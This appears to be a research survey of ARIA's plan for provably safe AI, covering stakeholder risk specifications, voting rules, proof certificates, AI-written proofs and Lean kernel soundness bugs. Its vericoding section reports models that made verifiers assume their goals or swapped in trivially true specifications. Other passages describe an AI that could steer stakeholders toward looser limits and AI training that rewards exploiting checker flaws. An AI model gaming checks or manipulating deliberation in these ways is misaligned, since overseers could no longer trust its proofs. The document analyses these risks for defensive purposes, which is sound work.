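In Dalrymple's plan, a group of stakeholders deliberates about the risks it would accept, and an adapted frontier model takes part in what his diagram calls a "risk + benefit dialogue". The model then turns the group's conclusions into patches to the specification. People review these patches, as they do patches to the world model.

For an electricity grid, a hospital manager might first ask for no power cuts at all. The AI could explain how much spare generation that would take and what it would add to bills, then ask about particular cases, such as whether a ten-minute cut would be acceptable if the hospital's own generator started within ten seconds. If the manager agrees, the AI could draft a definition of "Harmed" that excludes brief power cuts to buildings with working generators. A patient who depends on a ventilator at home might object to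 this definition, and the group would have to discuss it again.

People who cannot read the formula would discuss the AI's translation of it. Experiments can test whether they would notice a mistranslation. Ammann hopes the tools will also help when knowledge is tacit, incomplete or spread among several parties. For example, a control-room engineer may know from experience which substations cause trouble but never have written it down.

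In the 2024 diagram, the same model conducts the dialogue and drafts the formal text. An AI that dwelt on the cost of spare generation and mentioned blackouts only briefly could lead a group to accept a looser limit. The formal text would match what the group said, so a reviewer who compared the two would find nothing wrong. To catch this, someone would have to examine the conversation as well, or have a different AI explain the same risks to a second group.

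### The sociotechnical teams

Dalrymple first placed this work in the machine-learning part of the programme. He later moved it to the part that builds the shared tools, because he wanted several academic groups to work on it openly. ARIA offered £3.4m for projects of up to 18 months, due to start in March 2025, and chose six teams.

Three of the projects deal with the content of specifications. Markus Brill, then at the University of Warwick, leads one on combining people's safety preferences. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute lead "Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society". Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads "Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure".

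Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI leads a project on "Law-following AI", which suggests that limits could also come from existing legislation. A team from the University of Birmingham and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security works on verifying an AI's safety while protecting private information.

Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations leads a project on AI-enabled governance of organisations that develop advanced AI. In its call, ARIA asked how such organisations could take account of risks to the public when they decide what to release or publish. It proposed that teams stress-test the governance of whichever organisation won the machine-learning award, and that the winner write the resulting procedures into its bylaws. That award, ARIA's largest grant, has since been cancelled, so ARIA can no longer make the procedures a condition of it, though other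 AI developers could still adopt them.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Lowe co-wrote, proposes aligning AI and institutions together by means of "thick models of value", which are meant to capture what people care about in more detail than a ranking of options can. The extra detail could be useful in a specification. If a resident ranks a strict limit above a loose one, their reasons might indicate what they would say about a kind of accident that nobody mentioned, which the ranking alone does not.

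### Why no rule for combining views is neutral

Even well-informed stakeholders will disagree. Suppose a grid is short of power and someone has to lose supply first. Households would cut off factories first, then shops, then homes. Factory owners would choose shops, then homes, then factories. Shopkeepers would choose homes, then factories, then shops. If each group has one vote, a majority would cut off factories before shops, shops before homes, and homes before factories, so majority voting can't settle the order.

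Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is general. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) explains that he wanted a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent ranking for society, and that compares any two options using only people's views of those two. With three or more options, the only such rule that also respects unanimous preferences is one that always follows the same person. Brill likewise says in Oriel College's *New computer science fellow researches algorithms for fair decision making* that no voting rule has every fairness property, so people have to choose which properties matter most in a given setting. Choosing the rule is therefore another human decision behind the specification, even if a computer then applies it.

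A single number is easier to agree on. Suppose five people want limits of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻³. The median is 10⁻⁴, and the most cautious person cannot move it by demanding 10⁻⁹ instead. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends median-based rules for numerical thresholds. It treats the joint choice of what to measure and where to set the limit as an open problem, and the sample formula requires that choice. The median can also fail a minority. If the two most cautious people are the ones on ventilators, three people with much less at stake outvote them, and the limit is looser than either of them wanted.

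### Rules that let a minority object

The main result so far from Brill's team on this difficulty appeared in September 2026. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to, given what its members think of each one. One of their examples is deciding which dispatch actions an autonomous grid may take without human approval. Each person scores every option and marks the ones they accept. A rule then returns all the options that deserve consent, which could be every option or none, and somebody later chooses among them.

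The simplest rule accepts any option that at least a fixed share of people accept. Dong and colleagues prove that only such threshold rules judge each option independently and meet some basic fairness conditions. But a threshold cannot distinguish mild objections scattered across the population from a strong objection shared by one group.

A second rule, the disapproval veto core, gives groups a veto in proportion to their size. A group *S* out of *n* people can block an option if all its members reject it and the share of options they all prefer to it exceeds 1 − |*S*|/*n*. With 100 people and ten possible specifications, the threshold for a group of 35 is 65%. If the 35 agree with one another, they can block any of their three least preferred specifications that they reject, because they prefer at least seven of the ten to each.

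This rule can accept an option that hardly anyone wants, as long as no group is large and united enough to block it. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a variant that compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who accept the option. If the other 65 people accept a specification, the 35 objectors now have a strength of 35/65, or about 54%, and can block any of the five they like least. A group of 12 can still block only its least favourite. An option always fails if more than half of the people reject it. A final step removes options that lose to clearly better ones. If there is a remaining option that everyone accepts, this step removes every option that somebody rejects.

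Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets: people's judgements of AI answers to ethical questions, surveys about political elections, priorities for kidney patients, moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, and artificial voters. In 50 of the 319 cases about AI answers and 37 of the 60 about kidney patients, a simple majority threshold accepted at least one option that a minority should have been able to block. It never did so in the election or self-driving car cases. The proportional veto erred by accepting unpopular options. In all nine election cases, it accepted a candidate whom fewer than half the voters approved of, and in the median case only 4% approved of its least popular choice.

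The recommended variant made neither mistake, as Dong and colleagues had already proved it would. The more useful result is how often the simpler rules failed on real opinions, which suggests that protecting minorities matters in practice, at least for some kinds of question. However, none of the data came from an ARIA pilot project, and nobody in the five datasets was choosing a limit on risk. The mathematical results also depend on people reporting their views honestly. A company that wanted a specification that was cheap to meet could gain by pretending to find every strict one unacceptable.

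Whoever writes the list of options has a great deal of power under these rules. Suppose someone adds ten terrible specifications to the original ten. Before, the 35 objectors could block their least favourite of the original ten because they preferred the other nine to it. Now they prefer only nine of the twenty options to it, or 45%, which is too few to block it under either veto rule if the other 65 people accept it. They can still block the terrible options, but nobody would have chosen those. In ARIA's workflow an AI would draft the options, so people would have to review the whole list as well as the specification chosen from it.

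A continuous range of limits avoids some of this trouble, because nobody has to pick a list of separate values. Dong and colleagues' rules apply to such ranges, but computing the full set of acceptable options for them is still an open problem.

### Asking people only for yes or no

Few people could give a sensible numerical score to twenty formal specifications. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), co-written by Paul Goldberg, another member of Brill's team, studies how much a computer can work out from simpler answers. It considers a set of possible deployments and a group of stakeholders, each with a private minimum standard. A program proposes a deployment, and each person it asks answers only "accept" or "reject". The program has to find something everyone accepts or prove that no such thing exists.

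The proposals can be mixtures, such as sending 90% of the work to a fast system and 10% to a more cautious one. In an example from the paper, no single option satisfies all three stakeholders, but a mixture of 25% A, 60% B and 15% C does.

| Stakeholder | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Minimum | Value of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
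| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The program has no direct access to these values. To learn one person's standard, it first asks about each option alone. It then asks about mixtures of an option the person rejects and one they accept, repeatedly halving the range of proportions to find where the answer changes. Ten questions are enough to locate that point to within a thousandth, and a handful of such points determines every mixture the person would accept. To limit the number of questions, the program does this only for people who reject its current proposal. Even so, Choo and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders.

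A proof that no existing design satisfies everyone is also useful, because engineers can then stop looking for a compromise among those designs and make a safer one. However, a single person with an impossible standard can block every design. Aiming instead to satisfy as many people as possible makes the calculation much harder. That problem is NP-hard even with full knowledge of everyone's values, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

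Choo and colleagues assume that people judge a mixture by its average value and always answer consistently. Both assumptions are doubtful when lives are at risk. A patient may reject any mixture that uses a dangerous controller even 1% of the time, however good the other 99% is. The theorems are about ideal stakeholders, and a trial with real ones would show how well the results hold in practice.

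### Who has standing to set a threshold

Each of these methods starts with a group of stakeholders that has already been chosen. Dalrymple refers to "diverse groups of stakeholders" and Ammann to "affected publics", but neither thesis gives a rule for choosing the participants or for deciding whose view prevails if deliberation fails. Who decides on a specification is also a separate question from who counts in the formula. A specification can protect young children and people in neighbouring countries, even though the children cannot help decide it and the neighbours may have no vote.

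Bachmann and colleagues want stakeholders to include everyone affected, often the general public. Most of these people are not experts, so they would need time to learn and deliberate, or organisations such as charities and regulators could represent them. Bachmann and colleagues also accept that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight than others at a given stage. They suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set the weights, so that technical staff do not quietly overrule everyone else, though somebody would still have to appoint the council. The veto rules of Dong and colleagues measure groups by headcount, so a patient on a ventilator and a person with a holiday home in the area have equal weight unless someone decides otherwise.

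Before setting any threshold, people need to decide whether they want an AI to do the job at all. Bachmann and colleagues make this the first point at which the public should have a say. The sample formula cannot express a refusal, because it assumes an AI controller and only limits how dangerous that controller may be. In ARIA's plan, stakeholders could still refuse when they decide whether to deploy.

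Usually, developers set the limits instead. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never agreed on a tolerable level of risk from AI, and that the technology's promoters have set thresholds that suit faster adoption. It contrasts this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, who held that the risk people will accept cannot be separated from how they perceive it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the best current practice among frontier AI companies is to use thresholds based on what a model can do. Companies often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents require, and methods for judging whether a system's total risk is acceptable remain underdeveloped.

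These criticisms support ARIA's decision to fund the question separately from the engineering, but they also show that there is little existing work for the programme to draw on. Nuclear regulators have decades of accident records and legal authority behind their limits, while a specification from a research project has no such authority until a regulator or an operator adopts it.

### From stakeholders' views to a proof

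Ammann's stated aim is for specifications to reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". To meet this aim, people would have to know the consequences of a limit, think about them and still accept it, so an accurate record of their opinions would not be enough.

ARIA's call lists the instability of moral preferences, citing research by Boerstler and colleagues, as one of the problems that new methods need to overcome. If a person gives different answers to the same dilemma on different days, a rule for combining preferences will treat one day's answer as that person's settled view. The datasets that Dong and colleagues used record people's answers to surveys and dilemmas, so they cannot show whether the same people would agree with a resulting specification after seeing what it permits.

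Organisers could test this more directly by drawing two groups at random from the same population and having them deliberate separately about the same grid. If one group chose a limit of 10⁻⁴ and the other 10⁻⁶, the choice would depend more on how the meetings went than on what the public wants. Some months later, the organisers could also show the participants examples of accidents that the specification allows and ask whether they still endorse it. Such tests could show that people would not endorse a specification on reflection, but they would not prove that a specification is right.

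The papers from Brill and his colleagues also do not get from people's views to a proof about a controller. Dong and colleagues stop at a set of acceptable options, and Choo and colleagues stop at an acceptable mixture or a proof that none exists. To go further, someone would have to write the options as formal specifications that refer to a world model, get stakeholders' consent to some of them, and have an AI prove that a controller satisfies one.

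The rules of Dong and colleagues could fit this sequence well because they can return several acceptable options. If the AI failed to prove the strictest accepted specification, it could try the next without another round of meetings. But the step that removes options with clearly better rivals would often leave too few for this; in the kidney data, it left close to one option out of a hundred. Stakeholders might therefore prefer to keep second-best specifications on the list until engineers know which ones a controller can meet.

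The programme's change of plan is another obstacle. ARIA had hoped that some of the sociotechnical work would become mathematical specifications for training its safety-verifying AI, but the award that included this training was cancelled. Judging by the titles of the six projects, Ovadya's comes closest to producing such specifications, since its title combines them with deliberation. In May 2026, more than a year after the teams were due to start, Ammann still listed eliciting and combining preferences among the programme's open challenges.

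## Proofs: AI searches and a small program checks

Once people have settled on a world model and a specification, the next task is to prove that the controller meets the specification. ARIA delegates this task to AI more fully than it does any other task, because a program can check every step of a proof against fixed rules.

A proof is a sequence of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a rule of logic. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the AI can choose among 20 plausible moves at each. That makes about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences, very few of which reach the conclusion. The checker only reads the 50 steps and confirms that a rule allows each one. If a step is wrong, the checker rejects the proof, whether the AI made a mistake, guessed or tried to cheat. ARIA wrote in its May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". For the same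 reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof-writing one of the best uses of language models.

This argument covers only the proofs that the checker accepts. A failed search is harder to interpret because the controller may be unsafe, the world model may allow events that cannot happen in reality, or the AI may not have searched for long enough. A counterexample rules out the last explanation, but the search often finds none. Engineers then have to decide whether to retrain the controller, refine the model or use more computing.

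### One certificate from start to finish

Suppose a storm has left a grid with one fault awaiting repair. Each hour, the backlog rises by one fault with probability 0.1 or falls by one with probability 0.9. If it reaches zero, the storm is over and the process stops. If it reaches six, the town loses power, which counts as failure. Simulating 100,000 such storms would typically produce only one or two failures, too few for a reliable estimate of the risk.

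To prove a bound instead, an AI can look for a function *V* that gives a score to each size of backlog *x*. The score must never be negative, and it must be at least 1 at a backlog of six. From any backlog between one and five, the average score an hour later must be no higher than the score now. Any function that meets these conditions proves that

P(failure) ≤ *V*(starting backlog).

To see why, suppose the probability of having failed by a given hour is *f*. The score is at least 1 in those cases and never negative in the others, so the average score at that hour is at least *f*. But the average began at *V*(1) and has not grown, so *f* cannot exceed *V*(1), whichever hour we choose.

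The function *V*(*x*) = 9^(*x*−6) works. It is always positive, and it equals 1 at six. The average an hour later is

0.1 × 9^(*x*−5) + 0.9 × 9^(*x*−7) = 9^(*x*−6) × (0.9 + 0.1) = 9^(*x*−6),

which is exactly the present score. From a start at one, the chance of failure is therefore at most 9⁻⁵, or about 1.7 in 100,000. (The exact figure is 1.5.) The function is the certificate, and the checker needs only a few lines of arithmetic to confirm it.

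The AI could have reached this function by trial and error. The table shows what would happen to three proposals.

| Proposed certificate | Average score after an hour, as a multiple of the present score | Checker | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(*x*−6) | 0.65 | Accepts | 3,125 in 100,000 |
| 9^(*x*−6) | 1 | Accepts | 1.7 in 100,000 |
| 10^(*x*−6) | 1.09 | Rejects | None |

The first proposal is a valid proof of a nearly useless bound. A better searcher finds a tighter bound, and the checker rejects false bounds however poor the searcher is.

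Suppose the engineers misjudged the storm and the backlog really rises with probability 0.2. The function 4^(*x*−6) passes the same test, because 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 ÷ 4 = 1, and it gives a bound of 4⁻⁵, or about 98 in 100,000. The exact risk is 73 in 100,000, more than 40 times the first certificate's bound. The first proof was still valid, but its model was wrong. Given the correct model, the checker would have rejected the first certificate because the certificate's average score would grow by 89% an hour.

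If the engineers know only that the probability is no higher than 0.2, they can put that range in the model. For a probability *p*, the average of 4^(*x*−6) after an hour is the present score multiplied by 0.25 + 3.75*p*, a factor that is at most 1 for every *p* up to 0.2. A single certificate therefore covers the whole range, even if the probability changes from hour to hour. The resulting bound is 58 times looser than the one for 0.1, and only people who know about storms and repair crews can judge whether covering the wider range justifies the looser bound.

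### Certificates that AI has to learn

Dalrymple wanted one proof language to unify as many kinds of certificate as possible, so that an AI could use whatever valid argument it found. In the 2024 thesis, he included certificates based on supermartingales, which are processes whose average never grows, and barrier certificates, which separate a system's starting states from the dangerous ones by a boundary that the system cannot cross.

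Powers of nine are easy to guess, but a grid has thousands of changing quantities, and a neural network may control it. Ammann doubts that humans or AI could always write a proof for such a system as a neat formula. She sees more promise in neural certificates, in which a second neural network calculates the score. She gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example of the underlying idea. A Lyapunov function is like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which keeps falling until the pendulum comes to rest.

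To learn a certificate, an AI picks many states of the grid and calculates the neural network's score for each state and the average score a moment later. Wherever the score rises on average, training adjusts the network. A verifier then looks for violations that the sample missed and adds any it finds to the training data, and the cycle repeats. Training succeeds when the verifier can show that no violations remain.

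The final check has to cover infinitely many states, so sampling is not enough. Dalrymple's answer was to divide the state space into a finite number of pieces and prove a bound on each. A program can prove each bound by calculating the highest and lowest scores the network could give anywhere in that piece.

Ammann expects checking a neural certificate to take far less computation than finding it, but checking can still take a lot. If a program divides the range of each quantity into ten parts, two quantities give 100 pieces and twenty give 10²⁰, far too many to check one by one. An AI can reduce the number by using large pieces where the margin of safety is wide and small ones where it is narrow. It can submit this division as part of the certificate, and nobody has to trust its choice of pieces because the checker confirms that they cover every state and that the bound holds on each. For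 a national grid, even a good division may leave too many pieces to check.

### The vericoding results of 2025

ARIA's May 2026 call cites *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested how well nine commercial and open AI models could write programs from formal specifications, together with proofs that the programs met those specifications. The term "vericoding" contrasts with "vibe coding", in which an AI writes a program from an informal request and nobody proves anything about it.

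The tasks used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; Verus, which verifies Rust programs; and Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. If the verifier rejected an answer, the model received the error messages and could try again, usually up to five attempts in all.

| System | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
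| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The higher figures, which ARIA quotes, are what a team could achieve by running all nine models and keeping any proof that passed. This approach is reasonable when a machine can recognise a correct answer, but no single model did as well. Most of the tasks could also be solved in under 100 lines.

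The models usually wrote a plausible program easily but had more trouble with the proof. Dafny and Verus make the proof easier by passing much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while in Lean the AI has to supply more of the argument. However, a user of Dafny has to trust the solver, which is a complicated program, whereas Lean reduces each proof to steps that a small core program can check. In its February 2025 call for software teams, ARIA asked for a way to avoid this trade-off: support for Alethe, a format in which a solver records its reasoning so that a simpler program can check it.

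Some models used commands that tell the verifier to assume what it should prove, or replaced the required property with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues blocked these workarounds by using a separate script and keeping the specifications where the models could not edit them. People therefore had to protect the specifications as well as provide a checker.

Progress was already fast on an older set of 782 tasks, where the program existed and only the proof was missing. The best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model a little over a year later. Bursuc and colleagues also report 96%, again for several models combined.

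### AI proof-writing in 2026

By October 2026, AI was proving properties of software in everyday use. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes work with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length. Reading the proofs at one line per second without stopping would take almost six years, so the work makes sense only if nobody has to read them.

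Anthropic and Theorem started with tests that programmers had already written for fuzzing, a method that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. They converted each test into a specification that covers every input up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library.

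OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a program of 18,000 machine instructions that needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. While building the proofs, Claude found and prepared repairs for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. Some of the searches therefore failed because the program was faulty.

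For comparison, CompCert, a compiler verified by hand, took about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years. Claude's proofs are 1,800 times as long in total, but the length overstates the achievement. CompCert's proof shows that the compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates, a much stronger property than not crashing, and AI-written proofs may be longer than they need to be. The October work mainly shows that the labour of proving basic security properties no longer limits verification as it did when people verified seL4 by hand.

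A proof about source code requires trusting the compiler, because a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into a vulnerable one. Claude's proofs avoid this because they are about compiled code, but they rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They do not automatically carry over to versions of the same libraries for other kinds of processor.

A smaller project shows how a proof can fail to cover nearby code. As SoTA Letters recounts, a team at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib. The AI proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. In April 2026, the blog kirancodes.me reported that fuzzing had exposed a memory fault in the Lean software that the program runs on, and a way to make the program's archive reader fail. The theorem is about compression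 and does not cover either problem.

AI now writes mathematical proofs on a scale that no human team has matched. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so Claude's task was to fill in and formalise an argument that mathematicians already accepted.

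The following month, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers aimed at new results, and its models had spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, all without such code, because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that proof checkers are very good at catching.

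These results concern programs and pure mathematics, where the statement to prove is exact from the start. They make it plausible that AI could also find certificates for power grids, but they do not test this. A proof about a grid controller must also account for continuous physics, random events and a neural network, and ARIA still counts proofs about such systems among its research goals.

### Infrastructure for many agents

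Proofs of this size take a lot of computing power to check. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer soon ran out of memory, and that he could run the check only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The check was still mechanical, but an independent reviewer needed help from the company whose work he was reviewing.

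Ammann argues that existing proof software suits people who write one proof at a time, and ARIA is paying for new software that suits large numbers of AI agents. Its central part would be a database that accepts a claim only if it comes with a valid proof. If one agent proved that the load on a power line never exceeds 380 megawatts, every other agent could rely on that claim once the database had checked the proof, without repeating the work. The software would check each addition on its own, so adding a fact about one line would not require rechecking the whole grid.

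Checking speed matters because an AI learns from each rejection. An agent that tries 10,000 steps one after another waits almost three hours if each check takes a second, but only ten seconds if each takes a thousandth of a second. Ammann therefore wants the checker to run close to the AI model, possibly on the same machine, and to handle many proofs at once. Each agent would also work on its own copy of the database and share its changes later, so thousands of agents would not have to queue for one server.

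The database would store certificates beside the world models they refer to. If an engineer changed the chance of a new storm fault from 0.1 to 0.2, the software could find the certificate that depended on the old figure, test it again and return a counterexample. The next search would start from that counterexample.

Code that copies databases, remembers earlier results and runs checks in parallel makes it harder to keep the checker small, and an error in that code could let a false claim into the store. ARIA also wants to accept many certificate formats, each of which needs a checking program. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaborative effort in Lean, describes two practices that could limit the risk. One is to use tools that turn certificates from other programs into ordinary Lean proofs, so that one core program checks everything. The other is to replay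 a finished proof from scratch. Agents could use the fast system during their search, and a simple checker could replay the final proof before anyone relied on it.

### Choosing the axioms

Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements it assumes without proving, and people have to choose them. If an AI could add its own axioms, it could assume that the controller is safe, and the checker would accept the one-line proof because its logic is valid.

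Lean proofs normally rest on three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick a member of any non-empty collection without saying how. The last lets a proof group related objects and treat each group as a single object. Mathematicians have long accepted such principles, and the list is short enough for anyone to inspect.

Once people have fixed the list, a program can enforce it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) reports a machine-written proof in the theory of quantum computing and describes two automatic checks. One rejects the proof if it depends on any axiom except the standard three, or on the placeholder that Lean users write where a proof is missing. The other, a tool called comparator, takes the theorem from a separate file and confirms that the proof establishes that exact statement,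 so an AI cannot pass by proving a different one.

A proof about a power grid needs further assumptions, such as the rating of a cable or the chance of a new fault. These belong in the world model, where experts can review them. They must also be consistent, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. If a model includes the assumptions that a switch is always open and that it is always closed, an AI can prove both that the controller is safe and that it is certain to fail. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) verifies small programs for graphics processors. To guard against contradictory assumptions, it proves for each program that the theorem's assumptions hold in at least one concrete case.

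In the same project, the proofs run to 34,034 lines, while the definitions that describe the processor take 2,629. Because the checker verifies the proofs, a reviewer can skip them and concentrate on the definitions and the theorems' statements.

People lose something when they stop reading proofs. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts that he believes results Lean has verified, but he calls this an appeal to authority because he does not know for himself that a result is true until he has studied it. A grid operator may not mind, since a reliable guarantee is enough for the operator's purposes. But an engineer who works through a proof may notice that it depends heavily on one doubtful cable rating. If only a machine reads the proof, the AI or the software around it has to report such dependencies to the engineer.

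### When the checker is wrong

The arrangement depends on the checker rejecting every invalid proof. The *kernel* is the part of a proof tool that makes the final decision, and a *soundness bug* is an error that lets the kernel accept a false statement. One such bug is enough to undermine the arrangement, because an AI can derive any other statement from a false one.

Lean's developers repaired two soundness bugs within a week, less than eight months after Kleppmann wrote in December 2025 that sneaking an invalid proof past a checker was virtually impossible. *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding the first bug, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, which uses comparator.

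The second bug was more serious because it worked even against comparator. Ramana Kumar used it to publish a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance, according to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report.

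Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof tools besides Lean, including the widely used Isabelle. The risk increases as AI takes over the search. Human mathematicians rarely try to fool their own tools, but training that rewards an AI for accepted proofs also rewards it for finding a flaw in the checker. A false certificate for a grid controller would be harder to notice than a false disproof of a famous conjecture, because it would look like the result the controller's engineers were hoping for.

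One defence is to run several checkers written by different people. Lean's developers (2026) list versions in the programming languages C++, Rust and Lean itself, and they invite anyone to submit another. If two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one is faulty. But in the July case, the independent checker nanoda had a different bug from Lean's, and *The Lean Language Reference* explains that a single proof could exploit both. A third checker would have made such an exploit harder, but no number of checkers can rule it out.

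A stronger remedy is to verify the checker itself. In its May 2026 call, ARIA suggested this as a target for its cybersecurity teams. They would have to prove that whenever the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if an AI has designed the proof to deceive it. Researchers have done this for simpler logics. Candle is a verified kernel for the proof tool HOL Light, and its guarantee extends down to the machine code the processor runs. For richer logics such as Lean's, the work is incomplete. Carneiro wrote a checker for Lean in Lean, proved parts of the kernel correct and found a soundness bug in the process.

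People remain part of the trusted base even when a checker has been verified. Someone has to specify the logic that the checker should follow, and another checker has to confirm the proof that it does. The proof also cannot show that the axioms are free of contradiction. Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem established that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. People accept the axioms because mathematicians have used them for decades without finding a contradiction.

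A soundness bug in the checker is easier to recover from than a mistake in a world model. Once programmers have fixed the checker, they can rerun it on every stored proof to find the ones that no longer pass. They need access to the proofs to do this, and ARIA requires its cybersecurity teams to publish all their specifications and proofs.

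## Can people tell whether a formal statement says what they mean?

A proof checker can confirm that a grid controller meets its specification, but only people can say whether the specification is the one they wanted. Ammann needs them to be able to say so quickly, because she wants a small team to steer and audit the work of a far larger number of AI agents. She does not set out her reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

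1. If a program checks every proof, people mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them.
2. Specifications and assumptions are short and clear enough for people to examine.
3. People who examine a specification can tell whether it says what they mean.
4. So a small team can direct many agents, because it can leave the rest of their work to the checker.

The opening premise is sound, except that checkers are occasionally faulty and the software being run must be the same software that the proof is about. The claims about people are less secure. Ammann treats them as goals for the programme's interface projects, so evidence against them indicates how much the interfaces have to achieve but does not refute her plan.

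### How much there is to read

In favourable cases, people have very little to read. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, while Claude's proof of it is 13 million lines long. In the project that verified programs for graphics processors, a reviewer spending ten seconds on each line could read the definitions in one working day and the proofs in about twelve working days. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs about open-source libraries all concern essentially one property, that a program exits without crashing.

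These statements are short because mathematicians agreed long ago on what Fermat's theorem means, and nobody wants a program to crash. A statement of what one program should do can be longer than the program. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. One line of code keeps a single copy of each number, so that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. A user who wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once would expect 1, 3, 4. Stating the second reading exactly takes two lines. One requires every number in the result to occur just once in the original, and the other requires every such number to appear in the result.

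Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, reports that in larger programs one well-chosen invariant (a condition that must hold at all times) can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

A grid controller's specification looks shorter than it is. Dalrymple's sample formula fits on one line, but a reviewer also has to read the definition of harm and the world model behind it, which might cover thousands of generators and cables, to know what the formula permits. The second premise therefore holds best for general software properties, such as not crashing, and less well for the physical systems that the programme aims to reach later.

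### Reading a formula and foreseeing what it allows

Ammann expects specifications to use temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about the order and timing of events, with probabilities added. Suppose engineers want the load on an overloaded power line to come down within five minutes. In signal temporal logic (STL), which handles measured quantities and clock times, they might write:

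G(load > 500 → F[0,5] load < 400)

G means "always" and F means "eventually". Whenever the load exceeds 500 megawatts, it must fall below 400 at some point in the next five minutes. A controller could satisfy this by lowering the load to 399 for one second and then holding it at 499 for the rest of the day. If the engineers meant the load to stay down for half an hour, they need a different formula:

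G(load > 500 → F[0,5] G[0,30] load < 400)

Even trained people make these mistakes. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested students and researchers on linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of STL. The students had taken lectures on it, and most of the researchers worked in formal verification. The formulas were short and described things like coloured lights on a panel. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

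| Task | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula from English | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always" (G). Without the G at the front, the rule about the power line would apply only at the first moment. When reading formulas, about half of the 2021 students misunderstood "until". In this logic, "the backup runs until the main controller recovers" is true only if the main controller recovers, and a reader who misses that will think the formula allows for a permanent failure. The English questions also caused some of the trouble, since eighteen of the formulas the 2021 students wrote matched a reasonable reading that Greenman and colleagues had not intended.

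People made about half as many mistakes when reading formulas as when writing them, which favours letting AI do the writing. But these readers only had to say what a formula meant, which is much easier than foreseeing everything it permits, as an auditor must.

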